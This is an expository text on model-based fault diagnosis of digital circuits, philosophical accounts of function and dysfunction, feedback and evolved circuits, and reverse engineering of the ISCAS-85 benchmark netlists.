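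A *diagnosis* is a set of parts whose failure would account for the readings, so it must include at least one part from every conflict set. A1 and M1 are each in both sets, so either could be the only broken part. M2 is only in the first set, so it must be combined with a part from the second. A1 and M1 are each enough alone, which leaves M3 and A2. The minimal diagnoses, from which we cannot drop any part, are therefore {A1}, {M1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. For each diagnosis, we can also work out what the broken parts must be doing.

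| Broken parts | X | Y | Z | What the broken parts do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10 |
| M1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | M1 multiplies 3 by 2 and gets 4 |
| M2, M3 | 6 | 4 | 8 | M2 gets 4 and M3 gets 8, instead of 6 |
| M2, A2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | M2 gets 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12 |

In the last two rows, one fault hides the effect of another on G.

Each of the five parts can be working or broken, which gives 32 combinations. The two readings rule out only five: no fault, M2 alone broken, M3 alone broken, A2 alone broken, and both M3 and A2 broken. Each of the other 27 includes all the faults in at least one of the four minimal diagnoses, so those four are enough to identify all 27.

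### Three versions of the method

*Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior* (Davis, 1984) introduced *constraint suspension*, and *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting* (Hamscher and Davis, 1987) demonstrates it on this circuit. The program ignores the law of one part, keeps the laws of all the others, and checks whether they are consistent with the readings. With M2's law suspended, the laws of M1 and A1 require Y to be 4, but the laws of M3 and A2 require it to be 6. M2 therefore cannot be the only broken part, however it might have failed. Suspending the law of either A1 or M1 leaves no contradiction, and the calculation produces the faulty result shown in the table.

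*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) states the problem in formal logic. Each component law becomes a conditional, such as "if this gate is not abnormal, its output is the AND of its inputs". Something is broken if the readings contradict the assumption that no part is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts that we can call abnormal, while calling all the rest normal, without contradicting the readings.

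Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal *hitting sets* of the conflict sets, where a hitting set contains at least one member of each conflict set. If a proposed diagnosis missed some conflict set entirely, we would be assuming that every part in that set works, which is impossible. If it misses none, the parts we assume to be working do not include a whole conflict set, so there is no contradiction. The result holds for any system that can be described in a suitable logic. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022), a survey of diagnosis algorithms, still lists it as an important link between conflicts and diagnoses.

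De Kleer and Williams built a program, the General Diagnostic Engine, that handles any number of simultaneous faults and also recommends what to measure next. To choose a measurement, it needs an estimate of how often each part fails. If each part has a 1 in 100 chance of being broken, independently of the others, the chance that both parts in a particular pair are broken is only 1 in 10,000, so a fault in A1 or M1 alone is much more likely than a fault in either pair. Measuring X distinguishes A1 from M1, because X is 4 if only M1 is broken and 6 if only A1 is. Measuring Y does not, because Y is 6 in both cases.

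The program makes this choice by calculating *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible diagnoses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The best measurement is the one that leaves the lowest entropy on average. If we ignore the unlikely pairs and give A1 and M1 a probability of one half each, the entropy H is 1 bit, and measuring X reduces it to 0.

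None of these methods requires a list of the ways parts can fail or knowledge of what the circuit is for. But they use the component laws as standards as well as descriptions, since a broken multiplier does not follow the law for multipliers. When the circuit does not match the model, they presume that the model is right and a part is faulty. De Kleer and Williams point out that a scientist who finds a mismatch between a model and a natural system presumes the opposite and corrects the model. The derivation alone does not settle which to blame. Still, the standard applies to all multipliers of that type, so even one that is not in a circuit can fail to meet it.

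### Why function labels are not enough

Suppose the repairer knew only that A1 produces F from what M1 and M2 supply, and that A2 produces G from what M2 and M3 supply. Since F is wrong, A1, M1 and M2 are under suspicion. If the repairer took the correct G to mean that M2, M3 and A2 all work, only A1 and M1 would remain. Those are the most likely faults, but the repairer would have missed the two pairs, M2 with M3 and M2 with A2, in which the second fault cancels the effect of the first on G.

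It can also clear the only broken part. Suppose A2 instead output the larger of its two inputs. The labels would still be true, and the correct reading at G would be 6. If M2 alone were broken and output 4, F would be 10, but G would still be 6 because M3 supplies a 6. So whether a correct reading at G clears M2 depends on what A2 does with its inputs, which is a component law.

Reiter gives another case, a full adder made of two XOR gates, two AND gates and an OR gate. Its inputs are the digits 1 and 0 and an incoming carry of 1. The sum should be 0 and the carry 1, but the circuit outputs a sum of 1 and a carry of 0. A single fault can explain both errors, because one of the XOR gates feeds both outputs, and both are wrong if it outputs 0 instead of 1. Someone who labels the other XOR gate as producing the sum and the OR gate as producing the carry might look for two faults.

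An explanation by function can include the statement that A2 adds its inputs, and we could use that statement in the derivation. The problem is with statements about what a part is for. "M1 supplies A times C" is false if M1 is broken, and we can't tell from that statement what M1 supplies instead. We can drop the law of M1 from a derivation and keep the other four laws because none of them depends on M1 working. But if we described A1 as outputting AC + BD, we would have to give up that description as soon as we suspected a multiplier.

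### What knowledge of function adds

We can't tell from a derivation whether a discrepancy matters, because that depends on what the circuit is for. If F only controls a lamp that lights for any number above 5, a reading of 10 lights the lamp just as 12 would, and the repair can wait.

Knowing the functions of the parts can also shorten the search. Suppose the 32-digit adder, which has 284 gates, gives an answer whose seven rightmost digits are correct and whose eighth is wrong. If only one gate is broken, it must be in the seventh or eighth stage, which together have at most 18 gates, because a wrong carry from any earlier stage would have made the next digit wrong. A program could reach the same result from the netlist, but only by following signals through many gates that a person can ignore after recognising the stages.

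De Kleer and Williams acknowledged that even the number of minimal diagnoses grows exponentially with the size of the device in the worst case. They suggested grouping parts into modules, as Davis had proposed, and examining a module's parts only when there is evidence that the module is faulty, but they had not built this into their program.

V. Sembugamoorthy and B. Chandrasekaran developed a more thorough way of using purposes, called *functional representation*, in 1986. Pegah, Sticklen and colleagues (1993), in *Representing and Reasoning about Physical Systems from a Functional Viewpoint*, applied a version of it to the fuel system of the F/A-18, an American fighter aircraft. They divided the system into smaller and smaller subsystems and recorded each function under three headings. An entry for the equipment that moves fuel between the tanks in the fuselage might be:

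- **Provided:** the pumps have hydraulic pressure.
- **ToMake:** the tanks that feed the engines stay full.
- **By:** a chain of causes from the pressure to the fuel level.

Each link in the chain can refer to general knowledge or to the function of a smaller part. Someone tracing a problem can stop at a part they are willing to trust. They can also mark a function, such as supplying pressure, as missing and have the program work out the consequences. In *Constructing Functional Models of a Device from its Structural Description*, Thadani and Chandrasekaran (1994) treat understanding a device as having this kind of account, in which the device's functions arise from those of its components.

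The model by Pegah and colleagues covered about 70% of the fuel system's basic components, so the approach works on a machine of realistic size. They tested the model only informally, which makes it weaker evidence that functional descriptions help people find faults. Building it took about two calendar years, with a graduate student doing much of the programming. The technical manual described how the components operated but not their intended uses, so the team began by interviewing the manufacturer's engineers. Pegah and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult to assign purposes from the structure alone, because someone would have to derive the possible behaviours and then pick out the few the designers wanted.

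De Kleer and Brown needed some knowledge of purpose too. If one influence raises a flow and another lowers it, the directions of change do not determine whether it rises or falls, so ENVISION produces several possible behaviours. They accepted that choosing the right one takes further information, perhaps about what the device is for.

### Assumptions that remain in the component laws

Brown and de Kleer themselves admitted that the no-function-in-structure principle is unachievable as first stated, because there is no neutral way to divide a device into parts and write down their laws. Even a complete set of engineering drawings, or a list of every molecule's position, leaves something out, and what we leave out depends on which behaviour interests us. It is also hard to think about how a part behaves without imagining it in some circuit where it works.

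They replied by allowing *class-wide assumptions*, which hold for a whole class of devices, and forbidding assumptions about the particular device under study. For instance, a law for valves may ignore the random motion of molecules in the fluid. The usual laws of electronics rest on the assumption that a circuit is small compared with the wavelength of its fastest signals. Anyone using such laws should state the assumptions so that people can check them when something unexpected happens.

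This seems a good reply to the worry about cheating, because an assumption made for all digital circuits can hardly contain the answer to a question about one of them. The reply is less reassuring for repairs, where a fault may violate the assumption. For example, De Kleer and Williams assume that a part's behaviour does not depend on time, which excludes faults that come and go.

Hamscher and Davis discuss a similar problem with the direction of signals. Some programs of the period handled thousands of components, largely because the connections were sparse and the programs treated signals as travelling only in the intended direction. That assumption comes from how the device is meant to work, and it greatly reduces the number of suspects. But a broken gate can pull down the voltage at its own inputs, so the fault may lie downstream of the wrong voltage, where the program does not search.

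A splash of solder between two wires creates a connection that is not in the intended wiring. Treating every gap between wires as a part that might fail would create too many parts to manage. Davis's program starts with the intended wiring and turns to the physical layout of the board when that wiring gives no plausible explanation. Needing several independent faults to explain the symptoms can be a sign that the wiring is not as intended. Davis, Shrobe and colleagues (1982) had already argued in *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function* that assumptions about what can go wrong should be explicit and easy to withdraw.

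### Whether a broken part still has its function

Repairers naturally say that a broken multiplier is failing to perform its function. But on Cummins's account, a part has a function only if it can perform it. A multiplier that outputs 4 when given 3 and 2 would therefore not have the function of supplying their product, so it would not be failing to perform it.

Philosophers have mostly accepted that Cummins's account does not allow for dysfunction. Some, including Ruth Millikan, take this as a reason to define functions by the history of design or natural selection, so that a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. Others keep Cummins's account and deny that the broken part has the function. Christopher Boorse holds that a can opener that can't open cans has at most the typical or intended function of opening them.

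According to a recent argument, both sides conceded too much, because "can" is incomplete until we specify the conditions. An engineer preparing a rocket with an empty tank for tomorrow's launch may say that it can fly, since someone only has to fill the tank and press the button. If a villain runs to the button tonight, the same engineer may say that it can't. Both statements are true, because the engineer allows for filling the tank in the first case but not in the second.

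Similarly, a failing heart cannot pump efficiently under normal conditions but may be able to with medicine or surgery. It therefore has a capacity to pump efficiently, and the usual analysis of the circulation still applies. With treatment, the body can circulate blood efficiently because the heart can pump efficiently. On this view, a part is dysfunctional if it needs some condition beyond the normal ones to do its job. The argument leaves open what makes conditions normal, which could be statistics, evolutionary history or a designer's intentions.

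This view works well for a multiplier with a cracked joint. M1 would output 6 if someone resoldered it, and F would then be 12, so we can explain the wrong total by citing M1's function and the missing condition. The view is less convincing for a burnt-out chip. If replacing the chip's insides counts as a condition, then a bare patch of the board could also be a dysfunctional multiplier, since it would multiply if someone mounted a chip there, so the view needs some limit on which conditions count. It also doesn't help the repairer identify the faulty part, because with F at 10 and G at 12, A1 could be dysfunctional just as easily as M1.

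## Circuits whose parts change when they are connected

The derivations for the half adder and for the circuit of multipliers assumed that a part obeys the same law in the circuit as it does alone. Broad thought that this kind of inference failed for chemical compounds, whose behaviour he called emergent. The inference is usually safe for ordinary digital electronics, because engineers design the parts to behave the same way when connected. It needs more care when signals run in a loop, when a part affects whatever feeds it, or when no engineer designed the circuit.

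### A latch made from two NAND gates

A *latch* is a circuit that keeps its output after the input that caused it has gone. An engineer can make one from two NAND gates by feeding each gate's output into the other. If the inputs are s and r and the outputs are q and p, the wiring is:

- q = NAND(s, p)
- p = NAND(r, q)

In the half adder, we could work out N1 from the inputs and then move forwards gate by gate. Neither gate comes first here, so we have to look for values of q and p that satisfy both equations.

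| s | r | q | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | the opposite of q |

When both inputs are 1, each gate acts as a NOT gate, so q = 1 − p and p = 1 − q. These are the same equation, which has two solutions in 0s and 1s. A real latch's earlier inputs determine which solution it holds. If s drops to 0 for a moment, q becomes 1 and stays at 1 after s returns to 1. Similarly, a brief 0 at r makes q become 0 and stay there.

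Both gates follow the NAND table throughout, so the component laws have not changed, but the derivation also needs the starting state. Lynch and Musco (2018), in *A Basic Compositional Model for Spiking Neural Networks*, make the starting state part of the definition of a network. At each time step, a model neuron fires with a probability that depends on the neurons feeding it, and the connections may form loops. They prove that the outward behaviour of a combined network depends only on the outward behaviour of its component networks. Outward behaviour here means the probability of each sequence of outputs for every sequence of inputs, since a table of outputs for present inputs would not be enough.

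Sometimes we also need to know the gates' delays. Suppose both inputs are 0, so both outputs are 1, and then both inputs change to 1 at the same moment. Each gate now has two 1s as inputs and should switch its output to 0. Suppose the gate for q takes 2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to switch, the gate for p takes 3, and a gate does not respond to any input change shorter than its delay. After 2 nanoseconds, q falls to 0. The gate for p has then had two 1s for only 2 of the 3 nanoseconds it needs, so p stays at 1 and the latch settles with q = 0. If we swap the delays, it settles with q = 1.

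If the delays were exactly equal, both outputs would fall to 0 together, rise to 1 together and keep alternating forever. Real gates pass through voltages between those for 0 and 1, and a small difference or electrical noise eventually makes the latch settle into one state. Truth tables leave out those voltages, so we can't derive from them which state it will be.

"It stores one bit" is true, much easier to state, and all that most users of latches need. But it leaves out which input value changes the stored bit (0, not 1) and what happens when both inputs are 0. It also describes the pair of gates together. Neither gate stores the bit by itself, because each only holds the other's output steady.

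### Simulated cells whose connections run both ways

In the latch, p affects q through a wire that we can see in the diagram. A part can also affect the part that sends it a signal, through the same connection that carries the signal. This is called *back-action*. For example, if we connect two 1,000-ohm resistors in a row across a 10-volt battery, the voltage at the midpoint is 5 volts, and we might describe the pair as a part that halves a voltage. If we then connect a third 1,000-ohm resistor from the midpoint to the negative terminal, the midpoint falls to about 3.3 volts. The halving rule held only while nothing drew current from the output. But each resistor still obeys its own law, so we can derive the 3.3 volts from those laws.

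Designers of logic gates keep this effect small by making the inputs draw very little current. But in living tissue, neighbouring cells are often connected by *gap junctions*, channels that let charged atoms and other molecules pass in both directions. *Modeling somatic computation with non-neural bioelectric networks* (Manicka and Levin, 2019) simulated small networks of such cells to see whether they could act as logic gates.

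A voltage of about −80 millivolts across a cell's outer membrane counted as 0, and about +80 as 1. A training program then adjusted a weight for each junction and a threshold for each cell to make the network follow a chosen truth table. Of 100 five-cell networks trained as AND gates, 33 came within 1 millivolt of the target on average. Only one network in fifty did as well when trained as an XOR gate.

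Manicka and Levin next tried to make a NAND gate from a trained AND gate and a trained NOT gate. With electronic gates, an engineer would connect the AND gate's output to the NOT gate's input. They argued that this would not work for cells, because the AND gate's output cell would also receive signals from the NOT gate's input cell. These signals might push the AND gate into the wrong state, and the NOT gate would then receive the wrong input. They presented this as a possibility and reported no measurements of gates joined directly, so it is unclear how often it would happen.

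To solve this, they put a "bridge" of ten cells, arranged in a chain, between the gates. Only one bridge cell touched the AND gate's output, which limited the influence running backwards. The other nine touched the NOT gate's input, so that the signal would get through reliably. They left the two gates as they were and trained only the bridge, and the combined network then followed the NAND table.

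The gates themselves still had to be suitable for joining. Two features of their earlier training proved crucial:

- The gates had learned to work after a period of spontaneous activity before the inputs arrived.
- They had learned to output 0 millivolts when their inputs were at 0 millivolts.

When both inputs were 1, the output of the finished NAND gate stayed near 0 millivolts for a time before moving to the correct value. The truth tables for AND and NOT cover only the two extreme voltages, so they include neither this delay nor the voltage at which it occurred.

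So the component laws here are the equations for a single cell rather than the truth table of a gate, which may stop holding when the gate is connected to a neighbour. The equations already make the flow through a junction depend on the conditions on both sides, and the simulation derives the behaviour of the NAND gate from them in several hundred small time steps. "An AND gate followed by a NOT gate" is a fair summary of the design, but it gives no reason to think that the two will work together, because that depends on the bridge. All of this concerns a simplified model, and whether real tissues compute this way is a separate question.

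### A circuit evolved to tell two tones apart

A simulated cell has only the properties in its equations, but a real chip has many properties that its designers ignore. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) let an automatic design process use them. The chip was a *field-programmable gate array*, a grid of cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. Each cell could compute any logic function of two inputs and was linked to its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to set.

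The task was to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other. The tones were square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, with cycles of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. Each cell reacted in under 5 nanoseconds, less than 1/20,000 of the shorter cycle. The circuit had no clock and no outside components to time the input with, and many people thought the task could not be done.

The process began with 50 random settings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the setting by how far the chip's average output voltage differed between the tones. To form the next generation, it kept the best setting and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering earlier settings, favouring those with high scores. After about 4,100 generations, Thompson could see no faults in the output on an oscilloscope. All 5,000 generations took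 two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values, a form of ablation, and looked for the largest set that could be fixed together without harm. This left 32 cells that mattered. Fixing many cells at once reduces the risk that one cell compensates for the loss of another, a problem that also complicates ablation experiments on language models.

Some of these cells had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of those in the top left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing one at the bottom right badly damaged the circuit's performance, although the output of its logic function was not connected to anything. Two live connections did run across that cell. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. A netlist made from the chip's settings would not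 show either kind of interaction.

The circuit's behavior also depended on temperature. During the run, the chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. It gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above about 4.5 kilohertz and 0 volts for any below about 1.6 kilohertz. Heating or cooling the chip shifted these limits. At 43 °C, which Thompson reached with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the higher tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. At 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the lower tone sometimes rose to 5 volts.

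When Thompson loaded the best setting into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another setting from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations made it perfect. The circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same type.

A later analysis treated the cells as ordinary logic gates. On that assumption, every loop in two of the circuit's three sections settles to fixed values within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and should stay fixed until the input falls, 50 microseconds later for the high tone and 500 for the low one. The truth tables therefore imply that those sections are in the same state after a long pulse as after a short one. Measurements confirmed that nothing in the circuit was switching during the pulse. Yet the output was correct for the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse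 ending.

Computer simulations with many different delays never reproduced this, and neither did a copy built from separate small chips. One guess is that a stray capacitance on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. The rest of the circuit is easier to explain. When the pulse ends, one section starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the other two sections turn that difference into a steady output. The cells with no wire to the output lie on or beside the paths between the sections, and seem to adjust the delays. This is a fairly good explanation by function, but it doesn't explain how the circuit measures time.

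A derivation from truth tables gives the wrong answer here, but another derivation may still be possible. Logic gates are groups of transistors that amplify strongly, so their outputs are normally either fully high or fully low. Digital designers follow rules that keep the outputs that way at the moments that matter, but the evolutionary process did not have to. In Thompson's words, the gates are "not being used to 'do' logic". Nobody has found the transistors disobeying the usual physics, so there is no good reason to call the behaviour emergent in Broad's sense.

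Still, nobody has derived the circuit's behavior from physics. Thompson noted that designing such a circuit on paper would take linked equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. The equations would also need values measured on the particular patch of silicon used, since the same configuration worked less well elsewhere.

The truth tables were still useful for judging whether the circuit might run well for weeks and then misbehave, which engineers worry about with an unfamiliar circuit. The loops settle to the same logic values each time the input goes high, so this circuit is unlikely to build up a long-term fault.

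### What a derivation needs

These circuits suggest four conditions for deriving a system's behaviour from its parts:

- Connecting a part does not change its law. If neighbours act back on the part, the law has to include their effect, as the equations for a simulated cell do.
- We know the state in which the system starts, and the delays if the order of events matters.
- The wiring includes every route by which one part affects another, whether or not anyone intended it.
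- The description of a part's output keeps every difference that its neighbours respond to.

White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, defends something close to the first condition for chains of chemical reactions in cells. Biochemists often study the parts of such a chain separately and use the results to explain the whole. White argues that this requires the "local causal laws" to stay the same in the whole, and that these laws are often highly sensitive to context. In White's view, philosophers have worried too much about feedback. The latch supports this view, since it consists entirely of feedback and the laws of both its gates stay the same when they are connected.

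The last condition matters whenever we describe a group of parts without listing the state of each member. In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2016) compare two ways of doing this, averaging over the members and recording only the group's output while ignoring what goes on inside. They point out that averaging can hide differences that matter when the members do different jobs. In the half adder, for example, a sum of 1 with a carry of 0 stands for one, and a sum of 0 with a carry of 1 stands for two. Both pairs have the same average, but the next column receives only the carry. Recording the outputs separately avoids this mistake. In Thompson's circuit, however, recording each output only as 0 or 1 would not have been enough, because the cells were responding to finer differences.

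### Systems that are nearly decomposable

Outside mathematics, the conditions seldom hold exactly. In 1962 the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described a large class of systems in which they hold well enough. A system is *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods depends on them only through some overall quantity, such as an average.

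Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. For every degree of difference, a cubicle's temperature moves towards that of the other cubicle in its room at 1 degree an hour, and towards that of one cubicle in the next room at 0.01 degrees an hour. The difference between cubicles in a room then shrinks roughly as e^(−2t), where t is the time in hours, and the difference between the average temperatures of the rooms shrinks as e^(−0.02t). After three hours, about 0.25% of the difference within a room remains, compared with 94% of the difference between rooms, so one thermometer in each room is then enough to track the temperatures of its cubicles. After ten days, the whole building is at nearly the same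 temperature.

Conventional electronics is nearly decomposable because people design it that way. According to Thompson, designers usually break a system into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and then repeat this at higher levels. The bridge between the simulated gates also restricted interaction, by leaving only one cell in contact with the AND gate. Nothing in Thompson's evolutionary process favoured separate parts. Simon suspected that complex systems that are not nearly decomposable might largely escape our understanding, and the tone circuit has been hard to understand though it has only 32 working cells.

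However, we can derive what a system does even when it is not nearly decomposable. For example, the two gates of a latch affect each other as strongly as gates can, and we can still derive what they do. White similarly argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of independence to look for in chains of chemical reactions. Near-decomposability helps mainly by letting us replace the details of a subsystem with a summary, such as one temperature for a room or one stored bit for a latch. It is therefore particularly useful for saying what the subsystems are for.

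In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) examine how biologists find such explanations. *Decomposition* separates a system into component functions and component structures, and *localisation* assigns particular functions to particular structures. Both are useful rules of thumb, but they can mislead because they assume that nature divides up this way.

*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997), a later summary of this work, describes a common path in research. Researchers first credit a single part with a whole ability, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he assigned articulate speech to one area of the brain. They then divide the ability among several parts, and often go on to discover feedback between them. Bechtel holds that feedback does not make localisation hopeless, provided we can still say what each part does. One model of vision in macaque monkeys has 32 brain regions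 and about 300 sets of connections, roughly a third of those possible, yet researchers still assign colour, shape and movement to different regions.

Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, reply that neuroscience already contains explanations that use neither localization nor decomposition. Even a small circuit can fall between the two positions. In Thompson's circuit, we can assign the function of producing a steady output to particular cells, but so far nobody has been able to assign the timing to particular cells.

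## Recovering the purpose of an unlabelled chip design

Thompson's circuit is hard to explain because its netlist leaves out some of what affects its behaviour. Engineers also have to explain circuits of ordinary gates whose netlists are complete but don't show what any gate is for. They may have extracted the netlist from a competitor's chip to look for a stolen design, or from one of their own chips to check that nobody added a malicious circuit during manufacture. Working out what the gates are for is called *netlist reverse engineering*.

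The ten ISCAS-85 circuits illustrate what recovering a design's purpose involves. Bryan (1988), in *The ISCAS '85 benchmark circuits and netlist format*, describes how authors at a 1985 conference received them on magnetic tape. Researchers then used them to compare programs that generate tests for faulty chips. None of the circuits has memory, so their outputs depend only on their present inputs.

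Bryan explains the file format with a smaller circuit, c17, which has six NAND gates. If we call its inputs a to e, the wiring is:

- P = NAND(a, c)
- Q = NAND(c, d)
- R = NAND(b, Q)
- S = NAND(Q, e)
- first output = NAND(P, R)
- second output = NAND(R, S)

Substituting as we did for the half adder gives (a AND c) OR (b AND Q) for the first output and (b OR e) AND Q for the second, where Q is 0 only if c and d are both 1. These formulas are the whole input-output law, but it is hard to guess from them what anyone would use c17 for. The format has a field for names, which Bryan hoped would tell readers something about how the circuit used each signal, but the names in c17 are "10gat", "11gat" and so on, which don't show how the signals are used.

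### How three engineers found the functions

Bryan's table labels each of the ten circuits in a few words, such as "ALU and Control". (An ALU, or arithmetic logic unit, performs one of several operations on its inputs, and control signals select which.) But the labels do not show which gates do what. For *ISCAS High-Level Models*, Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes at the University of Michigan divided the netlists into standard blocks and identified the blocks' functions. They described the work in a 1999 article, *Unveiling the ISCAS-85 Benchmarks*.

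Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering*, list the clues they used:

- Some groups of gates matched standard components in manufacturers' catalogues.
- After identifying one block, they could look for more copies of it.
- Known blocks helped them trace *buses*, which are groups of wires that carry the digits of one number, and the control signals that several blocks share.
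- The netlists kept the original names of the connections, and related wires sometimes had similar names.

An engineer did most of this by hand. The first clue depends on knowing what designers of the period usually built. For example, the 74181 was a standard ALU chip, so the team was not surprised to find a similar adder in c880.

We can check a guess about a small block against its truth table. In c432, the team took one block to be a priority encoder, which outputs the number of the highest-priority active input. According to *ISCAS'85 Circuit Benchmarks*, a copy of the team's descriptions, they had to add an inverter to one of the block's outputs to get the right table. For whole circuits, they wrote models for computer simulation, and two colleagues checked them. Simulation can expose a wrong guess, but it can't cover every combination of inputs in a circuit like c7552, which has 207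 of them.

| Circuit | Gates | Inputs | Outputs | Recovered design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432 | 160 | 36 | 7 | Interrupt controller for 27 channels |
| c499 | 202 | 41 | 32 | Corrects single errors in 32 bits of data |
| c880 | 383 | 60 | 26 | 8-bit ALU |
| c1355 | 546 | 41 | 32 | Same function as c499 |
| c1908 | 880 | 33 | 25 | Corrects single and detects double errors in 16 bits |
| c2670 | 1,193 | 233 | 140 | 12-bit ALU and controller |
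| c3540 | 1,669 | 50 | 22 | 8-bit ALU for binary and decimal numbers |
| c5315 | 2,307 | 178 | 123 | 9-bit ALU |
| c6288 | 2,406 | 32 | 32 | 16-bit multiplier |
| c7552 | 3,512 | 207 | 108 | 34-bit adder and comparator with error checks |

People already knew that c6288 was a multiplier, so the team recovered only its structure. The circuit multiplies each of the 16 digits of one number by each of the 16 digits of the other, using 256 AND gates. It then adds the results with 240 full and half adders, which *ISCAS-85 C6288 16x16 Multiplier* shows in a 15 by 16 grid. A reader can therefore understand all 2,406 gates by understanding an AND gate, the two kinds of adder and the grid.

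The circuits c499 and c1355 show how easily a change of gates can hide a function. In c1355, four NAND gates replace each of the 104 XOR gates in c499, just as four NAND gates compute the XOR in the half adder. Another 32 gates only pass their input on. Someone who starts from c1355 has to recognise the XORs before noticing that they compute the checks of a *Hamming code*, a standard way to locate a wrong digit. They also need to know about Hamming codes already, because a netlist doesn't explain them.

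### Blocks with known equations

The team's *High-Level Model of c3540* includes a block that adds 6 to a decimal digit. The circuit stores each decimal digit in four bits, and a four-bit binary adder carries at 16, whereas decimal addition must carry at 10. Adding 6 to one of the digits first makes the adder carry when the original sum reaches 10. For 7 + 5, the adder computes 13 + 5 = 18, which gives a carry and a remainder of 2. If there is no carry, another block subtracts the 6.

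If the digit's bits are d₃, d₂, d₁ and d₀, the block's output bits, from left to right, are:

- d₃ OR d₂ OR d₁
- d₂ XNOR d₁
- NOT d₁
- d₀

These equations add 6 correctly for inputs from 0 to 9. They give 8 for an input of 10 and are also wrong for 11 to 15, but the designer could ignore those inputs because they are not decimal digits. So the description "this block adds 6" is false for six of the sixteen possible inputs, yet it explains the block better than the equations do, because it shows why the block is there and why a simple OR was good enough.

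The team knew the complete logic of M9, another small block in c3540, but could not tell what it was for. They guessed that it might translate between codes or encrypt something, and asked readers to write in with ideas. A further block had no apparent structure above the level of gates.

c2670 is hard to interpret because some of its parts are there to detect faults, which never occur in a working circuit. The circuit uses an adder to test whether a 12-bit number Y is larger than X. It inverts every bit of X, which gives 4,095 − X, and adds Y. The total reaches 4,096, and so produces a carry, exactly when Y is larger than X. *c2670 Benchmark Circuit*, also by the Michigan team, points out that the circuit has two identical adders with identical inputs. One of the circuit's outputs is 1 when their results agree, which they always do if nothing is broken. A derivation from the laws of working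 gates would show that this output never changes, but an engineer would recognise the duplicate adders as a common way of detecting faults.

### Running, comparing and searching

Computing a circuit's output for one input is fast. A program evaluates each gate once, in order, so c6288 takes 2,406 small steps.

Proving that two circuits agree on every input is much harder in general. We can connect each pair of corresponding outputs to an XOR gate and combine the results with OR. The new circuit outputs 1 exactly when the two circuits disagree, so they are equivalent if it never outputs 1. c6288 has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which is few enough to test them all. A 64-bit multiplier has 128 input bits, so testing every input at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

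The *satisfiability* problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some input makes a circuit output 1. It belongs to the class NP, which means that every "yes" has evidence a computer can check quickly. For SAT, that evidence is the input itself. SAT is also *NP-complete*, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. ("Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is *coNP-complete*. In coNP, every "no" has evidence that can be checked quickly, which here is an input on which the circuits differ. A fast test of equivalence would also solve SAT, because a circuit that never outputs 1 is equivalent to one that always outputs 0.

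Searching a netlist for an exact copy of a given smaller circuit is NP-complete if the smaller circuit can be any size. For a fixed pattern of five gates, there are at most n⁵ ways to place it among n gates, and a program can check far fewer by starting at one gate and following the wires. Azriel and colleagues note that real circuits have enough structure for such searches to be efficient. In practice, the greater problem is that an exact search misses circuits that differ even slightly from the pattern.

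Researchers often based stronger claims of hardness on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the hypothesis that a restricted form of SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported that week in *Computational Complexity*. Aaronson (2026) gives the new method's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), which is only slightly less than exponential, since √log n is still under 4 when n is a million.

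So the hypothesis no longer supports the argument that comparing circuits takes exponential time. It remains open whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem in NP has a fast method. If P does not equal NP, no method is fast for every case of SAT, equivalence or the general search for a smaller circuit. Even then, a particular pair of large circuits may be easy to compare.

### How programs recover modules today

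Modern chips have millions of gates or more, and automatic design tools choose and arrange them, so a catalogue of standard components is less helpful than it was for the Michigan team. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on recovering and analysing netlists and divides the analysis into four steps.

The first is *partitioning*, in which a program sorts the gates into groups. It may look for groups with many connections inside them and few between them, assuming that these were separate modules in the original design. Azriel and colleagues caution that nobody has shown how well densely connected groups match functions. Other programs look for the bits of a single number. The circuit usually processes these bits in the same way, so the gates around each one should form a similar pattern, and the same control signal often determines when they all change.

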